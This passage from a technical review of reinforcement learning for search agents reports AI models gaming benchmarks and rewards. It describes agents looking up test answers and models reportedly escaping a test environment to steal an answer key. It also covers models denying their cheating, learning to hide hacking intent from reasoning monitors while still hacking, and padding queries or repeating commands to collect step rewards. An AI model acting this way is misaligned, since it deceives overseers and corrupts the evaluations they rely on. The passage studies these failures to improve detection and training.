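A search agent can also cheat by looking up the test, a route that the sandboxed benchmarks leave out. NIST, the US standards agency, calls this solution contamination, meaning that an agent solves a task with information that the task's designers didn't intend it to have and that it wouldn't have in the realistic setting. One of NIST's examples is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software repairs. NIST searched old transcripts with an automated tool, and people then confirmed each case. The confirmed cases are reliable, but the agency warns that the tool may have missed others, so the counts don't show how often any model does this.

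In the most extreme case, two OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the company Hugging Face to get a benchmark's answer key. OpenAI disclosed this in 2026, according to SecurityBuzz's *AI Models Keep Breaking Their Own Rules*.

If an agent copies the reference answer from a page that leaks it, comparing the two answers can't detect the leak because they match. Retrieval recall counts finding that page as a success. The rollout would also pass tests of whether the answer depends on the retrieved evidence, because it does. The only sign of the leak is the page itself, so a tester has to inspect the sources or block them.

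The effect on a score is simple to work out if the extent of the leak is known. Suppose agents can find the answers to a share $c$ of the questions, and that this raises their accuracy on those questions from $a$ to $b$. The overall score then rises by

$$c\,(b - a)$$

If 5 percent of the answers are online and accuracy on those questions rises from 40 to 100 percent, the benchmark score rises by 3 points. That could reverse the order of two agents with close scores, but it wouldn't make a weak agent look strong.

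METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, gives a larger figure for cheating in general. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February–March 2026)* (2026) found cheating in at least 16 percent of successful runs on tasks of eight hours or more. If all of those runs would have failed without cheating, a reported success rate of 50 percent would drop to 42 percent. Some might have succeeded honestly, in which case cheating inflated the success rate by less, while undetected cheating would mean it inflated the rate by more. These tasks aren't search questions, so the 16 percent shouldn't be used as an estimate for BrowseComp.

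A leak during training would inflate the score and also teach the model to search for test answers, because GRPO would reinforce the queries that turned up the answer page. Leaks are a risk in both training and testing on the open web. Recipes that search a fixed collection, such as Search-R1's copy of Wikipedia, mostly avoid them. A check for leaked answers would make R1-Searcher's gain with Google easier to interpret.

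### Reading the model's reasoning

Researchers can see in the logs that an agent opened a file, and they may be able to learn why from its reasoning. Among the exploits that Thaman recorded in models with visible reasoning, 72 percent came with an explicit justification and the other 28 percent had none. One model wrote that reading a metadata folder would be "much more efficient than scanning hundreds of megabytes of raw logs". Most of these justifications present the exploit as good sense, so a monitor that looks for language suggesting guilt would miss them.

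Asking the model afterwards whether it cheated works worse. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that most of the models in the AI Security Institute's cybersecurity tests wouldn't admit to cheating when asked. A search agent's reasoning may also be wrong about the evidence, as DeepResearcher's was when Ma and colleagues replaced its search results with a single word.

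Training can make a model's written reasoning even less informative. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) trained a model on coding tasks and penalised it when a monitor found an intention to hack in its reasoning. The model largely stopped stating that intention but continued to hack.

A model penalised for mentioning shortcuts in its reasoning can avoid the penalty by taking fewer shortcuts or by not writing about them, and the reward is the same either way. Anyone who counted only the shortcuts mentioned in the reasoning would have reported a large improvement. After training with such a penalty, a fall in admitted cheating is no longer evidence of less cheating, so the developer needs a separate measure, such as file logs or a hidden score. Baker and colleagues advise developers not to put strong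 optimisation pressure directly on the reasoning. The same problem would probably affect a search agent penalised for phrases such as "I already know the answer", because it doesn't depend on files or code.

Monitors that read whole rollouts have the same problem. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) points out that penalizing detected hacks can teach a model to hack in ways the monitor can't detect, so a monitor that works early in training may miss hacks later.

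In *Steering RL Training*, a penalty kept hacking near zero when the monitor was perfect. When the researchers made the monitor wrong 10 percent of the time, the model still learned the hack in one of three runs, and the hacking rate averaged 15 percent. A monitor that read the model's internal activity was only 80 percent accurate during training, yet the hacking rate stayed at zero. The kind of mistake a monitor makes evidently matters more than the number of mistakes, as it does with graders. Some models also learned to exploit flaws in their monitors.

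Discarding the flagged rollouts instead of penalising them left a hacking rate of 0.9 percent even with the perfect monitor. Correct programs that also replaced the test function weren't flagged, so training kept reinforcing the replacement.

Hu and colleagues' method lets the model learn from hacks that a monitor detects, but confines that learning to a separate set of weights, which they remove after training. In their experiments, removing those weights also removed hacks that the monitor had missed, presumably because the model had learned both kinds in them. They tested the method only with small models and simple monitors.

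## Does rewarding the intermediate steps work better?

An answer reward gives every query in a rollout the same credit, and one possible improvement is to reward the queries themselves. Search-R1's developers tried this, and accuracy fell in most of their runs. Several methods in earlier sections use similar rewards, including DeSA's retrieval stage, the citation checks in *Proof-of-Use* and CaRR, and EchoSpec's bonus for finding the right articles.

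### The case for scoring only the answer

Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, kept Search-R1's training questions and test sets and changed the reward. They first added credit for using the tags correctly, with a weight $\lambda$:

| | Correct format | Bad format |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | $1$ | $1-\lambda$ |
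| Wrong answer | $\lambda$ | $0$ |

Jin and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.4 for models with 7 billion parameters and 0.2 for those with 3 or 14 billion. Raising it made the reward rise faster in training, but raising it too far lowered final accuracy. Base models gained most. With GRPO, the 3B base model's average exact match rose from 31.2 to 38.2 percent and the 7B base model's from 35.0 to 42.0 percent. Accuracy fell in four of the twelve comparisons, although Jin and colleagues call the improvement consistent. Three of those four involved instruct models, which can already follow a format.

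Next they added a reward for retrieval. A well-formed rollout with a wrong answer earned an extra 0.1 if the retrieved passages contained a reference answer. These are the average exact-match scores for base models:

| Model | Algorithm | Format reward only (%) | With retrieval reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B | GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B | PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B | GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

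Raising the retrieval weight lowered accuracy further. Jin and colleagues suggest that the model already learns to write good queries from the answer reward, because a query that finds the evidence makes a right answer more likely. They also think rewarding a matching string may steer the model away from better ways of searching. They give one figure per setting, and even the largest drop, 4.9 points, is no bigger than some differences between seeds in the 0.8B study. It's safer to conclude only that the retrieval reward didn't help.

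Another of their experiments shows how much a model can learn about searching from an answer reward. When they trained the 7B base model with a search engine that returned random passages, it soon stopped searching and averaged 24.1 percent, close to the 27.6 percent that Search-R1's control model averaged without a search engine. With BM25, an older method that matches keywords, the model searched more and more to make up for poor results, and averaged 35.2 percent. With the best engine, it searched in moderation and averaged 43.0 percent.

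So a model can learn from the answer reward whether searching helps. Learning which of two reasonable queries is better is harder, and the experiment doesn't test that. The model also has to try searching before it can learn from it. A 7B model that its developers had already trained for reasoning seldom called the search engine early on. It reached 34.4 percent with PPO and collapsed to 10.0 percent with GRPO.

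### Scoring one query at a time

The retrieval bonus went to the whole rollout, so it rewarded a wasted query as much as the query that found the evidence. *IG-Search* (Liang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) scores each query separately by its information gain, which is how much the search results raise the model's probability of the correct answer.

The calculation starts from a finished rollout. For search $t$, the training program takes the text up to that point, including the passages the search returned and the model's short summary of them. It then computes $\ell$, the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the reference answer $a^*$ after this text, $C_t$. Next it swaps the passages and summary from that one search for a pair from an unrelated question and computes $\ell$ again. It does this with three random pairs and subtracts their average:

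$$\mathrm{IG}_t = \ell(a^* \mid C_t) - \frac{1}{3}\sum_{j=1}^{3} \ell\big(a^* \mid C_t^{(j)}\big)$$

Random passages are a better comparison than no passages, because removing the passages also shortens the text, which can shift the probabilities on its own. A 3B model averaged 43.0 percent exact match when the comparison used random passages and 40.3 percent when it used none.

In one example the question is "Who is the father of the father of modern experimental psychology?", and the answer is Maximilian Wundt.

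| Query | $\ell$ with its results | $\ell$ with random results | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| father of modern experimental psychology | −2.07 | −3.59 | 1.52 |
| Wilhelm Wundt father | −0.41 | −1.15 | 0.74 |

The first search raised the typical probability of each answer token from about 3 to 13 percent, and the second from 32 to 66 percent. The second search scored lower because the first article had already named Wundt's father.

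Finally, the program adds $0.3 \times \mathrm{IG}_t$, divided by the number of tokens in the query, to the advantage of each query token. It adds nothing to the reasoning or answer tokens. If the first query has five tokens, each gets about 0.09 on top of the rollout's ordinary advantage.

Liang and colleagues add this bonus after GRPO has normalised the scores, so a good query can earn credit even when the whole group fails. In one example, all five rollouts failed to name the director of the Best Picture winner of 1994. One searched for "1994 Academy Award Best Picture winner" and got a passage naming Robert Zemeckis, but answered with the producer's name. Its query had a gain of 1.58, compared with 0.08 for another rollout's query, "best picture movies". The share of questions on which every rollout failed fell from about 58 percent at the start of training to 10 percent at the end.

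The raw measure can penalize a sensible query when the model can already answer the question. A query about when the Eiffel Tower was completed returned a passage that mentioned both 1887 and 1889. The extra year slightly lowered the model's confidence in 1889, so the query got a gain of −0.24. Liang and colleagues therefore ignore gains between −0.5 and 0.5, multiply the remaining negative ones by 0.1, and compress those above 3.

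Over three seeds, the 3B base model averaged 43.0 percent, compared with 40.5 percent for the baseline, AutoRefine. The gain was 3.5 points at 1.5 billion parameters and 2.1 to 2.5 points at 3, 7 and 14 billion. Each training step took about 6 percent longer. The model searched 1.3 times per single-fact question, where one search was enough, compared with 2.0 for AutoRefine, and about as often as AutoRefine on multi-hop questions.

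This is good evidence that credit for single queries helps, but AutoRefine is not an answer-only baseline, because it rewards summaries that contain the reference answer as well as token F1. Liang and colleagues list Search-R1's 3B base model at 31.2 percent, which would put the total gain over Search-R1 near 12 points. Jin and colleagues gained 7 of those points with a format reward alone.

### Comparing documents instead of probabilities

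LeTS and SubSearch use signals that take less work to compute. In *LeTS*, Zhang and colleagues score each search by the documents it returned. When the rollout's answer is right, a search scores 1 minus its largest overlap with any earlier search, so one that returns the same five documents again scores 0. When the answer is wrong, a search scores by its overlap with the documents that a successful rollout found for the same question. These scores only adjust the ordinary advantage. A search one standard deviation above its rollout's average gets 10 percent more credit after a success and 10 percent less penalty after a failure.

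*SubSearch* (Petcu, Kanoulas and de Rijke, 2026) lets the model split a question into up to three sub-questions. Two scores come from an embedding model, which turns texts into vectors so that similar texts lie close together. The first measures how similar the retrieved passages are to the sub-question. The second measures whether the sub-questions cover the original question without duplicating each other. Both scores count only if the final answer is wrong.

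| Method | What it scores | Extra labels | Model | Answer-reward baseline (%) | With step rewards (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeTS | New documents, or documents shared with a success | None | 7B instruct | 39.0 | 41.6 |
| SubSearch | Match between passages and sub-question; quality of the split | None | 3B base | 31.2 | 36.7 |

The LeTS averages cover four multi-hop test sets, and the SubSearch averages cover all seven sets. Both gains are less solid than they look. About 2.2 of LeTS's 2.6 points come from Bamboogle, where the model answered 11 more questions correctly. On the other three sets, it gained about half a point on average. LeTS's reduction in searches is more convincing, since the average fell from 3.0 to 2.1 per question with no loss of accuracy.

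Petcu and colleagues trained SubSearch with both step scores and a format reward, while their baseline, Search-R1, had neither, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the step scores. With the same 3B base model and GRPO, Jin and colleagues reached 38.2 percent using a format reward and no step scores. The instruct version of SubSearch averaged 30.3 percent, below Search-R1's 33.6. In SubSearch's ablation, the step scores helped on HotpotQA and hurt on Natural Questions, where few questions need to be broken into parts.

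### Why do the results disagree?

The answer may depend partly on what counts as relevant. On the Citibank question, the query that finds 1812 is essential, but Jin and colleagues' retrieval reward gives no credit for a passage that doesn't name Madison, though it would credit one that mentions him for an unrelated reason. Information gain is graded and so less brittle, but it too would give the 1812 query little credit unless the model can already connect the year with the president. LeTS would credit the query in a failed rollout if a successful one had found the same passage.

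The effect of a bonus also depends on which tokens receive it. In Liang and colleagues' tests, the average was 40.3 percent without a bonus and 43.0 percent with a bonus on the query alone. It fell to 42.2 percent when the bonus also covered the reasoning, and to 41.3 percent when it covered every token. Jin and colleagues' bonus reached every token, including those of the wrong answer. This explains a smaller benefit better than a loss, since Liang and colleagues' bonus still raised the average when it covered every token.

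Jin and colleagues added the retrieval reward, with a weight of only 0.1, to the format credit, so a 7B rollout that found the evidence but answered wrongly received 0.5, half as much as a correct one. GRPO can also magnify the retrieval reward, as it does other small differences within a group. If all five rollouts answer wrongly and only one found the evidence, that one gets an advantage of +2. IG-Search and LeTS avoid this by making their adjustments after the normalisation. The magnification can't be the main cause of the losses, though, because it doesn't arise in PPO, and the PPO runs lost more.

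The methods also differ in when they reward intermediate steps. Jin and colleagues rewarded retrieval throughout training, whereas DeSA dropped its retrieval reward in the second stage and did slightly better than a constant mixture of retrieval and answer rewards. SubSearch gives its step scores more weight while the model is mostly failing and less as its answers improve. Both schedules make sense because partial credit is most useful when the model rarely earns full credit, but there is little evidence for either.

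Model size explains little of the variation in how much rewarding intermediate steps helps. The gain from IG-Search hardly changed between 3 and 14 billion parameters, the gain from LeTS was larger at 7 billion than at 3 billion, and the effect of Jin and colleagues' retrieval reward showed no clear pattern across model sizes.

The length of the task probably matters more. Removing the information-gain bonus lowered the score of Liang and colleagues' model by 1.9 points on single-fact questions and 3.3 on multi-hop ones. But even the multi-hop questions took only two or three searches, while an agent repairing software may make a hundred tool calls before it gets a score.

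### Agents hack step rewards too

Scoring each step gives the model more to exploit. IG-Search therefore divides its bonus by the query's length. When Liang and colleagues removed this division, every token of a query received the full bonus, and the model learned to write abnormally long queries to collect it more often. This is reward hacking by the earlier test, because the extra words raised the reward. Removing the division also eliminated most of the method's benefit, leaving an average of 40.8 percent.

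Penalties caused the opposite problem, since a model can avoid being penalised for a bad search by not searching. When Liang and colleagues left negative gains at full strength, the model's searches fell towards one per rollout, while the standard version settled at about 1.85. Its average exact match was 39.1 percent, lower than that of a model trained with no bonus.

Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Lean4AgenticRL*, encountered reward hacking on longer tasks, such as repairing software or working at a command line. Their agent first writes a plan. A language model turns each stage into conditions that should hold when the stage ends, and the stage earns +1 if they do and −1 if they don't. Programs, including code in Lean (a language for machine-checkable proofs), check some of the conditions, and a language model judges the rest.

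If a condition requires the agent to try a fix, test it and try again, the agent can mislead the judge by running the same test command several times without fixing anything. Wang and colleagues responded by listing simple patterns that a program can recognise, such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. They penalise steps that match a pattern and give no reward for steps that don't, so that the agent has no new reward to collect.

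They also limit the effect of the stage scores. A failed rollout scores −1 and a successful one +1, and a stage can shift this by 0.2 after a failure or 0.5 after a success, so no failure can outscore a success unless the successful step matches a forbidden pattern. The stage scores apply only when all the rollouts in a group fail or at least 75 percent succeed, when the outcome reward is least informative.

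A 9-billion-parameter model solved 44.0 percent of SWE-bench Verified before training. After 30 steps, it solved 56.0 percent when trained with the penalties and 49.4 percent when trained without them. Without the penalties, repeated commands rose to 66.8 percent above the untrained model's level, and the agent filled its context with placeholder commands. This hack eliminated more than half of the improvement. With the penalties, these patterns almost disappeared, but the model could still use tricks that aren't on the list of penalized behaviors.

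Unlike those in IG-Search, the penalties here did not discourage the agent from using tools, probably because the forbidden commands had no legitimate use. The agent could avoid them without giving up anything useful, whereas a poor search query is often a legitimate attempt to find information.

Wang and colleagues also compared their method with GRPO using outcome rewards alone. On the software tasks, the outcome-only run improved for 15 steps, then fell back to about its starting level by step 20, while the run with step rewards kept improving to the end. This supports step rewards for long tasks, but with only one short run of each kind, the fall could be due to chance.

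### What theory predicts

The debate began in mathematics, when Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on steps, using school problems. Final answers were about equally accurate under both, but feedback on steps led to fewer errors in the reasoning. A year later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) found that step feedback was clearly better for a different task, choosing the best of 500 solutions. It trained graders on the same solutions with three kinds of label: a large grader's verdict on each step, the same large grader's verdict on the whole solution, and a check of the final answer. The graders trained on step verdicts chose best at every amount of training data. Those trained on final-answer checks did worst, partly because some solutions reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. Neither result carries over directly to search,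 where a query can be well formed and still find nothing.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, asked whether outcome data are inherently harder to learn from. They suppose that each step has a true reward and that the learner sees only the total. The learner looks for a step-reward function whose sums best fit the observed totals, then trains on those estimated step rewards. For a policy $\pi$, the error in its predicted total reward is at most, up to a constant,

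$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{n}}$$

where $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of rollouts, $\mathcal{R}$ the set of candidate reward functions and $\delta$ the chance that the bound fails. $C$ measures coverage. It is the largest ratio between how often $\pi$ takes some action in some situation and how often the policy that collected the data did so.

If $C$ stays moderate, learning from outcome data requires more data than learning from step data by at most a factor that is a power of the task's length, $H$. Jia and colleagues conclude that any gap seen in practice probably comes from the algorithms. But for a fixed error, this bound still allows the number of rollouts to grow with $H^3$, so a task ten times as long could need a thousand times as many.

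Tool use fits the theorem's assumptions badly. The theorem requires a fixed set of rollouts from one policy, a set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and a total reward equal to the sum of the step rewards. An exact-match reward meets the last condition only trivially, because every query gets 0 and the answer gets the whole score. Such step data would add no information to the outcome and wouldn't show whether a query was useful.

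Coverage is a bigger obstacle. In a board game, many sequences of moves lead to the same position, so the data can cover a position without covering every route to it. For a language model, the situation is the entire text so far, which only one sequence of tokens produces, so $C$ can grow exponentially with the length of the rollout. One could group texts by what the model has found, so that all texts in which it has found 1812 count as the same situation, but the theorem doesn't provide such a grouping.

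Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, makes this objection and reaches the opposite conclusion for long processes. If each step passes on only a fraction $\eta$ of the information about earlier steps, the information the outcome gives about a step shrinks exponentially with the step's distance from the end. In Emadi's factory example with 10,000 test items, the final inspection can be used to judge steps up to about 47 stages back when $\eta$ is 0.85, and 72 when it is 0.90. Correlation between rollouts limits the benefit of sampling more of them. If their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, any number of rollouts provides at most as much information as two independent ones.

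*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) falls between these extremes. It finds that step labels reduce the number of examples needed for a chain of $n$ steps by a factor of about $n/\ln n$, which is 6.7 for 20 steps and 21.7 for 100. That result assumes that no step is redundant, but search agents often repeat themselves. Both theories also assume that the step labels are correct. The scores in IG-Search, LeTS and SubSearch only estimate whether a query was useful, so these methods may not get the full advantage.
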